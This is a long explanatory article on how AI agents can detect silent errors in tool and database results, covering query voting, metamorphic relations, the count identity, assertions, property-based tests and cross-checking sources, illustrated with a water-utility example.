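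Agents that query databases often write several queries in SQL, the standard database language, run them all, and choose the most common result. They group queries by result because differently worded queries can be equivalent. In a typical version, described in *ReToolSQL* (2026), the model writes 16 queries and the program discards those that fail or return nothing before choosing the result with the most votes. The method relies on correct queries agreeing with each other more often than wrong ones, which tend to fail in different ways. Discarding empty results is risky, because the right answer to "which households used no water in June?" may be that there were none. Voting among queries from several models seems to help more than voting among queries from one. According to *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026), the system PET-SQL gained 0.8% on a standard benchmark from voting with one model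 and up to 6.9% with several.

Because all these queries run on the same database, their agreement is evidence that the model translated the question correctly, but not that the numbers stored in the table are correct. If all 16 queries filter on "households" and the database ignores the filter, all 16 return 405,000.

### When the answers differ

Two answers can differ only in format, without either being wrong. *AskWise* (2026) examined 100 SQL queries whose results didn't match the reference answer, and in 46 of them the output columns differed. One query, for example, returned a year and a staff size in the opposite order to the reference. A program that compares results therefore needs to ignore differences in format. The one in *SALUS* (2026) ignores column order, capitalization and small rounding differences, and handles a percentage compared with a fraction (12 and 0.12) as a special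 case.

Results can also differ because the question is ambiguous. *SpotIt* (2025) gives the example of asking for the legal status of the valid cards in a card game, which could mean the status of each card or a list of the different statuses. Two correct queries, one for each reading, can therefore return different results. The water question has the same problem if it is unclear whether "households" includes care homes.

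In *Probing Ambiguity* (2026), a system writes and runs one query for each reading of the question, then keeps one reading for each distinct result. If all readings return the same figure, the ambiguity doesn't matter for this answer. If the figures differ, the agent can give each with its reading or ask the user which reading they meant. This only works if the model translates every reading correctly, because a mistake in one query looks like a second reading. In *AMBROSIA* (2024), an early test of ambiguous database questions, Llama 3 70B often wrote several queries with different results even for questions that had only one reading. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects more generally that counting different answers confuses the ambiguity of a question with the model's ignorance.

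When the tool is itself a language model, rewording a question can also make a correct answer look wrong. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 350 logic questions and on reformulations of each, such as a double negation or the passive voice. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it was consistent across all versions of only 60.3% of them. An agent that flagged every answer that changed under rewording would have flagged at least 39% of the correct ones. o4-mini was consistent on 96.9%, so the false alarm rate of this check depends heavily on the model behind the tool.

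*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) found that paraphrased queries often retrieve entirely different documents. Keeping the documents fixed made the answers more consistent, but some variation remained. Rewording a web search may therefore return different sources, and two different answers may only mean that the sources disagree.

An agent can tell an error from an ambiguity by writing out the exact town, dates, customers and unit that each query asked for. If these differ, both figures may be right. If they match and the figures still differ, at least one figure is wrong, unless the data changed between the calls. Suppose the query by name returns 238,000 and the query by code returns 225,000, and both asked for household use in the same town in June. The agent can then repeat both queries and also request the town's full name and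 district. If the 238,000 comes back with the neighbouring town's name, the agent can discard it because it is for the wrong town.

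## Relations that correct results must satisfy

An agent that doesn't know how much water a town's households used can still test whether household use and all other use add up to the town's total. Testing an invariant like this usually takes extra queries. Their answers should differ by an amount the agent can calculate, so a tool that returns the same wrong number every time can fail the test.

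### Testing a program without knowing the answer

Software testers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A test normally compares a program's output with the right answer, and testers call the source of that answer an oracle. Many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists, but a tester can run the program again from the destination to the start. If every connection works in both directions, the two distances must be equal. The tester can also pick a point on the returned route and run the program from each end to that point. The two distances must add up to the original one.

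Rules like these are called metamorphic relations. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines one as a necessary property of a function over several inputs and their outputs. "Necessary" means that every correct program satisfies it, though a faulty program may too.

In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for 25 and correctly reports that it is in sixth place, even though a mistake in the code makes the search skip an entry whenever it moves to the right. When the tester searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, the program wrongly reports that neither is in the list. The relation therefore tests the program rather than one output, and a broken relation doesn't show which output is wrong.

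Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, applied the idea to databases, where a bug can drop a row from a result without any error. They split a query into three, which return the rows where some condition is true, the rows where it is false, and the rows where the database can't tell because a value is missing. Together the three results must equal the result of the original query. This method found 175 bugs in widely used systems such as MySQL and SQLite, and 77 of them produced wrong results rather than errors or crashes. The method also needs only one database. A slide from the 2020 conference talk of the same title quotes the makers of CockroachDB, who could not use Postgres to check their system because the two interpret some queries slightly differently.

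### The count identity

Dip and colleagues use a two-way version of this split while an agent is working. Their system, SilentGuard, is part of the harness and sends the extra queries itself. Suppose a query counts the records that meet some conditions *T* and a further condition *C*. Every record that meets *T* either meets *C* or doesn't, and none does both. With *N* for the count, ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", it follows that

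$$N(T \land C) + N(T \land \lnot C) = N(T)$$

Under the count identity, the results for a filter and its negation must add up to the unfiltered total. The identity also works for sums such as water volumes, as long as each cubic metre belongs to exactly one account. In the correct data, households used 225,000 cubic metres and everyone else used 180,000, for a total of 405,000. A database that ignores the "households" filter will normally ignore "not households" too, and return 405,000 for both queries and for the total. The identity then fails, because 405,000 + 405,000 is 810,000. Unlike a plausibility check, this test doesn't require knowing how much water households normally use.

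It does less well on the other three water faults (the neighbouring town's other users are assumed to have used 190,000 cubic metres):

| Fault | Households + all others | Reported total | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Households" filter ignored | 405,000 + 405,000 | 405,000 | Fails |
| Copying error in the published figure | 255,000 + 180,000 | 405,000 | Fails |
| Litres labelled as cubic metres | 225,000,000 + 180,000,000 | 405,000,000 | Holds |
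| Neighbouring town | 238,000 + 190,000 | 428,000 | Holds |

The copying error shows up only if the utility calculated its total before the error occurred. If someone added up the published figures afterwards, the total is 435,000 and the identity still holds.

The harness has to repeat the test for each condition in a query, because the database might ignore one and apply the rest. The June query has three conditions (town, month and type of customer). If the database ignores only the town, household use in all towns plus other use in all towns still equals total use in all towns, so the test on "households" passes. Each condition takes two extra queries to test. In tests on a synthetic catalogue with six types of fault, checking only the last condition flagged 88.0% of faulted results, and checking every condition flagged 97.2%. The full check needed 5.2 extra queries on average and raised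 no false alarms when the catalogue had no fault. Stopping at the first failure reduced the extra queries to 2.3 for faulted results, but a correct result still needs the full check.

### Checks that need fewer queries

A value swap takes one extra query per filter. The harness replaces "households" with "businesses" and compares the two figures. If both are 405,000, the database has almost certainly ignored the filter. This also works with an API that can't process "not". But different figures show only that the filter has some effect. If the API joins the conditions with "or" instead of "and", the count is wrong but still changes with the value, so the swap misses an error that the count identity would catch. The swap can also raise a false alarm on small results, for example if both values match no records.

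When a tool returns the records themselves, the harness can test each one against the filter without sending another query. One business account in a list of households shows that something went wrong. The harness can also check that no record appears twice and that the length of the list matches the total the API reports. If the API returns 100 accounts and reports a total of 20,000, the agent has only the first page. These checks are good at finding records that don't belong in the list, but they can't find a missing record if the reported total leaves it out too.

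The easiest check is to compare the request with the API's published list of parameters before sending it. If the agent read documentation that gives a filter's name slightly wrong, the harness rejects the request, and the agent gets an error instead of a wrong number. This check covers only names, so it doesn't catch a misspelled value in a valid filter or a mistake in a filter that is part of a longer search string.

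An agent can't use every check on every tool. Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations in the documentation of 13 public APIs. All 84 had a published parameter list, 56 allowed a value swap, 47 allowed tests on individual records, and only 25 allowed the count identity. Of the 16 operations that look up a single item by its identifier, 11 allowed only the parameter check. These APIs are well documented, so the checks probably apply to a smaller share of operations elsewhere.

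### How public APIs handle a wrong request

Dip and colleagues used a version of the same comparison in their survey, which found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research APIs. They sent each API a query without a filter, the same query with the documented filter, and the query with two or three plausible but wrong filter names. For instance, they sent `organism=human` to NCBI, the American biomedical database service, which expects `human[orgn]` inside the search text. Ten APIs returned the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name, with no warning. The other five rejected the wrong names with an error.

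| API | Count with the misnamed filter | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| Europe PMC (biomedical papers) | 291,095 | 15,436 | 19 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife observations) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

The value swap flagged 26 of the 28 wrong names that the APIs ignored. It would be most useful in cases like iNaturalist, where the result was off by a factor of 1.6. A plausibility check could catch an error by a factor of 691 but would be unlikely to catch one that small.

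The researchers also found two other faults. Six of the 14 APIs they could test returned fewer records than requested, without an error, when a query asked for more records per page than the API allows. Three APIs ignored a valid filter if its value had a typo, such as a bad date. The researchers sent these three APIs 15 queries with such typos, and the count identity or the value swap flagged each one, with no false alarms on the correctly spelled versions. The survey does not show how often agents make these mistakes.

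*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial APIs from 27 vendors, looking mainly at wrong values rather than wrong names. For each parameter, the researchers compared a call without it, a call with a valid value and a call with an altered value that a language model might write. If the altered value gives the same result as no value, the API has ignored it. In one search for people by job and company size, the API required the range to be written as "51,200". Given "51-200", it returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range. Li and colleagues credit this relation to earlier work on testing web APIs, in which researchers wrote the relations by hand, but their own program derives the test calls from each API's published schema, a machine-readable description of what the API accepts.

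The way an API states its rules made a large difference. Where the schema itself limited the values, for example with a list of allowed terms, 0 of 111 altered calls failed silently. Where only a sentence in the description did, 44 of 61 did. The first result says little about the vendors, because a gateway between the researchers and the APIs checked every request against the schema and produced 110 of the 111 errors. It does show that a harness could extend the parameter check from names to values wherever the schema lists them. Such schemas are uncommon. Among 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% had any limit that a program could check. (The gateway belongs to an organisation with which the researchers are affiliated, which they disclose, but the public descriptions come from an independent directory.)

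The two studies define faults differently. When a misspelled value returns no records, Dip and colleagues treat the result as correct, since nothing matches that value. Li and colleagues treat it as a silent failure if a valid term for the same thing would have returned records. In the search for people, the job level "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none. Neither the count identity nor the value swap would catch this. The count identity holds because no one matches "vice_president" and everyone matches "not vice_president", so the two counts still add up to the total. Swapping "vice_president" for "vp" changes the count, so the filter seems to work. The agent needs the list of accepted terms to catch the error.

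### Relations learned from correct responses

For many tools there is no obvious relation to test. A program can then look for one in responses that are known to be good. An early system of this kind, Daikon, observes the values in a running program and proposes relations that held every time. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, do the same with tool results. Their program reads responses from fault-free runs and accepts a rule if it held in every response and there were enough of them. The rules below are among those it looks for. The examples apply them to the water utility:

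| Kind of rule | Minimum evidence | Example | Correct response that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number is always positive | 3 results | Volume used | A correction to an earlier bill |
| Value comes from a small set | 4 results with at most 8 different values | Customer is a household or a business | The first farm |
| One number is a linear function of another | 4 results with at least 3 different values | Charge = 2 × volume + 10 | A new tariff |
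| Response repeats part of the request | 2 results | Town code | The same code written differently |

The rule in the last row could catch a result for the neighbouring town, which the count identity misses, if the agent queried by town code and the response includes a town code.

The last column shows why a learned rule is weaker evidence than the count identity. The rule has held so far, but the next correct response could break it. Dip and colleagues use the same kind of rules alongside their exact checks, and they estimate the false alarm rate of a rule that has held *n* times as 1/(*n* + 2). For a rule based on three responses, the estimate is 20%. The best-supported rule in their experiments had held 52 times, which gives about 1.9%, still above their 1% limit for treating a failed check as proof. Their harness therefore withholds a result that breaks an exact relation but only adds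 a warning to one that breaks a learned rule.

In Panthi and Abdelfattah's test on simulated multi-step tasks, the learned rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. If 5% of results were wrong, about three quarters of the flags would be correct. The program mined the 15,041 rules from 400 tasks in under two seconds, without calling a language model.

The detection rate depends heavily on the type of fault. It fell to about 46% on faults that the researchers transcribed from a published list of production incidents, which were written by someone who didn't know which rules the program could learn. On the smaller of the two models in that test, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 in which the error was inside plausible text. The rules didn't help detect wrong counts. Dip and colleagues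 found that learned rules fired in 3.5% of runs with a faulty count and 6.2% of runs without one. A wrong count is still a positive whole number in the right field, so the error can be found only by comparing it with other counts.

### When the relation fails but the number is right

Even an exact relation raises false alarms if its assumptions don't hold. The count identity assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. Suppose that 10,000 of the 180,000 cubic metres of other use belong to accounts with no customer type on record. Many databases can't compare a missing value with anything, so they will include these accounts in neither "households" nor "not households". The two parts then add up to 395,000 instead of 405,000, although the household figure of 225,000 is correct. Rigger and Su's third query, which looks for records with missing values, would account for the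 difference, but SilentGuard doesn't send it.

Data can also change between queries. Li and colleagues saw one count go from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 within two calls. They sent each basic query twice to measure this drift, and discarded 37 altered calls to five APIs whose results did not repeat. Seventeen of these had looked like silent faults. Drift affects both of the main count checks. The count identity requires equal numbers, so a small change causes a false alarm unless the check allows some tolerance. A small change can also hide an ignored filter from the value swap, which requires the numbers to differ. In a test on iNaturalist, four wrong answers passed the value swap for this reason. The count identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

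The identity can also fail when the agent's original figure is right, because a fault may affect only the extra queries. For example, if the API drops the word "not", it returns 225,000 for both halves.

To see how the count identity copes with unfamiliar faults, Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types after they had finalised SilentGuard, and ran 36 counting tasks on each without a language model:

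| New fault | Wrong counts (of 36) | Wrong counts flagged | Correct counts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search also matches words with the same stem | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not" leaves out records with an empty field | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of the database doesn't respond in time | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Records counted more than once through their tags | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Paging skips records with tied values | 9 | 9 | 27 |
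| Search index loses information | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 79 | 43 |

The check flagged nothing for two of the six fault types. With the faulty "not", all 36 counts were right, but with word stems the check missed every wrong count. Overall it flagged 60% of the wrong counts, compared with 97.2% of faulted results for the faults it was designed for. It also flagged 51% of the correct counts. Each of these 43 flags pointed to a real fault in the API, but the agent would have reported the right number.

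### Wrong results that fit together

The more serious misses come from errors that affect every query in the same way. For example, if a search for "farm" also finds "farming" because it matches word stems, the matching and non-matching records still add up to all records. The neighbouring town and the litres with the wrong label pass for the same reason. *Detecting Logic Bugs of Join Optimizations in DBMS* (2026) describes a similar problem in database testing, where some bugs make several ways of running a query return the same wrong result.

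Dip and colleagues also built an API that inflates every filtered count and adjusts its answers to the check's queries so that the identity still holds. Checking every condition caught at most 2.8% of the API's wrong counts. Checks that rely only on the API's own answers can do little against such a fault.

The agent can also send the wrong request. Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars through a car sales API. The documentation mentioned only "used or new", and the models searched for "used" in all 23 cases. The API handled the request correctly and returned 21 plausible cars. To catch this error, a check would have to compare the request with what the user wanted.

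This kind of error seems to be common on real APIs. Dip and colleagues tested whether the count identity would have caught 60 wrong answers that agents had given despite SilentGuard's other checks. They replayed the agents' final queries on six public APIs that accept filters inside a search text. The identity would have caught 8 of the 60 errors. In 14 cases the agent had dropped one of the two conditions, so its final query had only one term. In the other 38 the identity held because the agent had written a different query whose results were consistent, such as one with plain words in place of a named field. The identity raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers.

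## Assertions and tests written by coding agents

An agent that can write and run code can test its data without relying on checks built into the harness. It can fetch the individual accounts behind a total and write assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of those accounts (`assert` statements in Python). If an assertion fails, the agent gets an error message instead of a wrong number. In Kraishan's experiment, agents reacted to error messages much more often than to wrong values.

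### An assertion block for the water figures

Suppose the agent has loaded June's household accounts into `rows`, a table with one line per account, using pandas, the usual Python library for tables. It has also asked the database for the households' monthly total, `reported`. It could then run this:

```python
assert rows["volume_m3"].dtype.kind in "if"          # volumes are numbers
assert rows["account"].is_unique                     # no account appears twice
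assert (rows["town_code"] == "0417").all()           # right town
assert (rows["customer_type"] == "household").all()  # households only
total = rows["volume_m3"].sum()
assert 50 <= total * 1000 / 50_000 / 30 <= 400       # litres per person per day
assert abs(total - reported) <= 0.01 * reported      # accounts add up to the total
```

Each of the four silent faults breaks exactly one of these lines:

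| Assertion | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes are numbers | Volumes stored as text, which Python would string together instead of adding | Any wrong number |
| No account appears twice | Double counting | Missing accounts |
| Right town | The neighbouring town's 238,000 | A wrong town code that the agent also used in its query |
| Households only | The 405,000 from the ignored filter | A business recorded as a household |
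| 50 to 400 litres | Litres labelled as cubic metres | The other three faults |
| Accounts add up to the total | The copying error (225,000 against 255,000) | The other three faults, which affect the accounts and the total alike |

The block works this well only because the agent has the individual accounts, each with a town code and a customer type. If the database returned just the total, the agent could use only the range assertion.

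Assertions can pass even when the data is wrong. An empty table passes the lines on uniqueness, town and customer type, because a statement about every row is true when there are no rows. The range line still fails, because the total is zero. Pandas also skips missing values when it adds up a column. If a tenth of the volume were missing, the total would be 202,500 cubic metres, or 135 litres per person per day, and only the last line would stop the program. Correct data can also fail an assertion, for example if a household has two meters and the database lists its account once for each.

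Errors can also arise after loading, often in a join, which combines two tables by matching a column they share. Suppose the agent wants to split the 225,000 cubic metres by tariff and joins the 20,000 household accounts to a table of tariffs. If 1,600 accounts changed tariff in June and the table lists both their old and new tariffs, the join returns those accounts twice. At average use for those accounts, the total rises to 243,000 cubic metres, or a plausible 162 litres per person per day.

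The agent can stop this error by comparing the number of rows before and after the join:

```python
assert len(joined) == len(rows)
assert joined["account"].is_unique
```

The check needs both the row-count line and the uniqueness line, because a join can drop accounts that have no tariff as well as duplicate others. If the join drops 1,600 accounts and duplicates another 1,600, the row count stays at 20,000 and only the uniqueness line fails.

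### What a round trip tests

A round-trip test applies an operation, then its reverse, and checks that the original value comes back. For example, an agent can save a table to a file, read it again and compare the two. This would expose a town code that went in as "0417" and came back as the number 417.

Two functions for converting units can also make a round trip:

```python
def to_litres(m3):
    return m3 * 1000

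def to_m3(litres):
    return litres / 1000

assert to_m3(to_litres(225_000_000)) == 225_000_000
```

The 225,000,000 here is in litres but mislabelled "cubic metres". The first function converts it to 225,000,000,000, the second converts it back, and the assertion passes. The calculation doesn't use the label, so the assertion would pass for any number with any label.

It doesn't fully test the conversion either. If one function multiplied by 1,000 and the other divided by 100, the assertion would fail, but if both used 100 it would hold. To test the factor, the agent can add `assert to_litres(1) == 1000`, which compares the code with a fact from outside it. To test the label, it needs a different outside fact, such as how much water people use. (With decimals, a round trip should allow a tiny difference, because computers round.)

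### Generating the inputs

In a property-based test, the agent writes a rule, and a program generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. Hypothesis, the main Python library for this, then simplifies the failing input to make the fault easier to see. For the tariff join, the rule could be that splitting the accounts by tariff never changes the total volume. If the generated tables can contain accounts with two tariffs or none, the test will probably find a violation within a few dozen tries, even if the agent never thought of those cases.

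Property-based tests can be much more sensitive than tests of single examples. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 40 Python projects by Ravi and Coblenz, in which one property-based test exposed about 50 times as many deliberately planted errors as the average test of a single example. Programmers still use them less, mainly because good rules to test are hard to find.

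Language models can now propose the rules, or properties, that code should satisfy. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, propose properties, test them with Hypothesis and report apparent bugs. In NumPy, the standard library for numerical work, it tested whether random samples from a distribution that allows only positive values were ever negative. Some were, because of a rounding problem, and the maintainers accepted a fix. The agent found another bug by running a round-trip test on a function that splits a dictionary (a lookup table) into pieces. Putting the pieces back together didn't give the original, because the function returned its first piece every time.

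The agent filed 984 reports at about $5.56 each. Two researchers reviewed 50 of them, drawn from the 80% that a model scored highest, and judged 56% to be real bugs. The two often disagreed before discussing the cases, which suggests that even people find it hard to say what counts as a bug in someone else's code. One false alarm came from a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent tested whether the date was always a Sunday and found years when it was not. The maintainers explained that the function was working as intended and that the difference came from another calendar system.

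According to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), this agent differs from an earlier tool, Proptest-AI, mainly in that it runs its tests and revises those that raise false alarms. Agents do well at finding planted bugs, where the right answer is known. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), a set of 100 problems built on 40 Python libraries, the best agent found 83% of the bugs. Asking for property-based tests in the prompt changed the share found by −8 to +42 percentage points, depending on the model. Shukla and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 on the same problems with two methods, which found 85% and 88% of the bugs.

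### Tests that share the author's mistake

Suppose the agent believes that June has 31 days. It divides the 225 million litres by 50,000 people and 31 days and gets 145 litres. If it then writes a test that calculates the expected value using 31 days, the test expects 145 and passes. A property-based test would also pass on a thousand generated totals, because the code and the test make the same mistake.

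Buggy code can also mislead whoever writes its tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked 11 models to write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, and ran each test on the buggy and corrected versions. They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the corrected one. For example, one method should treat two texts with the same letters as equal even when the program stores them in different formats. The buggy version treated them as unequal, and a model that had read it wrote a test requiring that result.

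In the study, models that read the buggy code wrote more misguided tests, and fewer tests that exposed the bug, than models that read the corrected code. Results improved when the model first described what the method should do and then wrote the tests from that description alone. Leaving the buggy code in the prompt alongside the description removed much of the benefit.

A test writer who can't see the code still needs to know what the result should be. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), one model wrote a small function from a short description, and a second model wrote tests without seeing the function. The second model also received either the full list of rules the function had to follow or an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases, and it wrote the same number of tests in both conditions. The first model then repaired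 its function wherever tests failed, and Haeri and Ghelichi checked the result with a hidden set of tests.

With the rules, the final code was correct 38 percentage points more often. The rules also removed false alarms. Without them, the tests rejected 33% of correct functions. In another comparison, testers who received the rules as an ordinary paragraph caught 27 of 30 faulty functions, while testers who only planned what to test caught 2. Writing twice as many tests without the rules hardly helped.

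The size of the gain depends on the set-up. The short descriptions deliberately left out rules that the functions had to follow, so a tester without the list had to guess them. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the rules made no difference. On six tasks where the rules came from published standards, such as the format of internet addresses, the gap was larger still. Tests written with the rules caught all the bugs, while those written without the rules caught 32%.

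Shukla and colleagues compared two sources of rules in 25 complete applications that coding agents had built from requirements documents. One testing agent wrote its first set of properties from the document before it opened the code, and the other worked from the code alone. Together they found 169 probable bugs, of which 70 turned up in both searches, 56 only in the search that began with the document and 43 only in the search of the code. (A language model that didn't know which agent had written which test decided what counted as a bug. The researchers checked 25 of its decisions and agreed with all of them.)

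One bug that both agents found shows what the requirements document adds. In a chat application, members with a certain permission may remove anyone who does not outrank them. The program checked this rule when deciding whether to show the "remove" button and again when carrying out the removal. For two members of equal rank, the button was hidden but the removal worked. The agent that had only the code noticed the mismatch but proposed changing the removal check. That check was correct, because the requirements document allows removal at equal rank.

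Working from the code can expose silent faults that few requirements documents would mention. Only the agent that did so noticed that a shop's cart turned an empty quantity into 1 and added the item anyway.

### How much the agents' own checks find

An agent's final answer shows little about how good its checks are, because the agent may have repaired its work along the way. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether each agent's solution was right when it began to check it. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, in which an agent works by typing commands, for example to write a script that waits for a database to start. Three language models then read the record of each run and marked the command that completed the agent's first full solution. The researchers replayed the commands up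 to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the benchmark's official tests.

| What Luo and colleagues measured | Average of ten agents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Solutions that passed the check and were correct | 51.52% | 30–67% |
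| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 24–76% |

A solution that passed its author's check was thus about as likely to be wrong as right, mainly because only 31.93% of first solutions were correct. With that share, a detection rate of 61% and false alarms on about one in ten correct solutions, Bayes' rule gives a passing solution about a 52% chance of being correct, close to the measured value. If only 5% of solutions were wrong, about 98% of those that passed the same checks would be correct, but only a quarter of those flagged as wrong would actually be wrong.

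The 99.53% is a generous count because listing a folder to see whether a file exists qualified as a check. The study's harness doesn't tell agents to check their work, so the models did this on their own. The detection rate is also generous because it includes cases where the agent didn't notice that the output contradicted the task. The labels also contain errors. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three judging models got all the labels right in 77% to 87% of cases.

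Stronger models did not detect a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's checks exposed 70% of its own. But GPT-5.5 got 49% of its first solutions right, compared with 12% for Qwen3.5-9B, so its remaining errors were probably harder to find. GPT-5.5 also repaired 75% of the errors it exposed, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B. Luo and colleagues concluded that agents need to get better at detecting and repairing errors, and then trained smaller models to do so.

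Some of the most useful checks in these tasks come from programs the agent did not write. In one task, an agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* equals *m* + *n* in a language whose compiler accepts only valid proofs. The compiler rejected the agent's first version and identified the faulty line, which the agent then corrected. A compiler applies fixed rules, so the agent's mistake about the proof can't affect the check. In this study, however, the tools worked normally and the agents made the errors.

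Coding agents may miss some errors because their tests print values more often than they check them with assertions. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which models tried to fix reported bugs in Python projects. In the test files, lines that print a value outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough files to compare. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 such lines and 5 assertions per task. A printed value helps only if the model notices that it is wrong, while a failed assertion stops the program even if the model would have missed the error.

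Between 52% and 60% of the assertions compared a result with one exact value. Only 4% to 9% allowed a range or an approximate value, or expected a particular error. An agent looking up an unknown quantity has no exact value to compare with, so it would need the kinds of assertion that these agents rarely wrote. Agents that analyse data may well behave differently from agents that fix bugs.

Asking GPT-5.2 for more tests did not lead to more solved tasks. It rarely wrote test files with the usual prompt, and it solved 359 of 500 tasks both with that prompt and with one that asked for a test file. The second prompt led it to use about 20% more output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). It also solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. When the researchers told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it read 49% fewer tokens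 and solved 13 fewer tasks. This drop is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss of six percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do without any checks.

Faulty tests could be one reason for the small effect. *REAgent* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests for a reported bug without further guidance, only 12.97% of the tests were correct. A test that reproduces the bug counted as correct if it failed before the accepted fix and passed after it, while tests of existing behaviour had to pass both before and after. A method that starts from written requirements raised the share of correct tests to between 23% and 46%.

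### Running the analysis on data without a pattern

An agent can also load the right data, run code without errors and still draw a conclusion that the data don't support. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, test for this by giving the agent data in which there is nothing to find. Their method applies to yes-or-no questions about a table, such as whether soccer players with darker skin get more red cards. The agent answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

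The researchers shuffle each column of the table separately. Every column keeps its values, but the values in a row no longer belong together, so any relation between columns disappears. They run the agent 100 times on the shuffled table and 100 times on the real one. They also vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, for example by adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with "feature1" and "feature2", or opening the question with a claim that the answer is yes. Two checks then compare the answers:

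- The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real table is reliably above 50. It redraws the 100 answers at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and passes if fewer than 5% of the averages are 50 or lower.
- The Overlap check compares the spread of answers on the real table, *f*<sub>real</sub>, with the spread on the shuffled one, *f*<sub>shuffled</sub>. It measures the area that the two curves share, which is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they are identical, and passes if the area is below 0.2.

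$$\text{OVL} = \int_0^{100} \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\, dx$$

With GPT-5.2-Codex as the agent, five of eleven published datasets passed both checks and five failed both. For the five that failed both, the agent's average answer was that there was no relation. But at least one run produced a yes for every dataset, so a user who ran the agent only once could have received an unsupported yes for any of the six that did not pass both checks.

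The remaining dataset, on Californian schools, passed only the Yes check. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a dataset on mortgage lending that passed both checks. The schools dataset failed the other check because its overlap was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the mortgage dataset. It would have passed with a limit of 0.3.

The agent sometimes gave a strong yes on the shuffled tables. In some of these runs it had misunderstood statistical significance. In others it had tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable result. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't replace the checks. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a rank correlation with the real share of 0.34 on the original tables and 0.18 on the shuffled ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

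The full procedure takes 200 runs per question. Five runs on the real table would have given the same verdict for most datasets, but the three closest cases needed many more. The datasets are also well known, so the model may have seen their published results in training.

Shuffling does not expose a silent fault in the data. Suppose an agent is testing whether towns with higher water prices use less water, but the low-price towns report their use in litres under the label "cubic metres". These towns seem to use a thousand times as much water as they do, so the agent will probably find a strong relation. Shuffling the columns removes the relation, so the agent passes both checks even though its conclusion rests on a wrong label.

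## Comparing with a second source

Data with a wrong label can pass every test an agent runs on them, so the agent may need to check them against a second source. In the water example, this check could expose any of the four faults, but only if the second source didn't get its figure from the first.

### Making the comparison

Suppose the database returns 238,000 cubic metres for June. The agent first picks a source that could give a different figure. The company that reads the meters and sends out the bills is a better choice than a local news site that quotes the utility, because the news site would repeat whatever the utility published.

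The agent then queries that source without mentioning the first answer. A search for "238,000 cubic metres" mostly finds pages that contain this number, and Tao and Yin warn that a model that has seen the first answer can anchor on it.

Next, the agent aligns units, dates and definitions. For example, the billing company might report 232.5 million litres for household customers from 5 June to 5 July. That is 232,500 cubic metres over 31 days, equivalent to 225,000 over 30 days. Correcting for the dates raises the difference between the two sources from about 2% to about 6%, which is the error from the neighbouring town. The agent also has to find out whether "household customers" includes care homes.

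Finally, the agent compares the figures within a tolerance set in advance. Choosing the tolerance involves the same trade-off as choosing the limit in a plausibility check. A tolerance of 3% would flag the 238,000, while 10% would let it through and still catch the other three faults.

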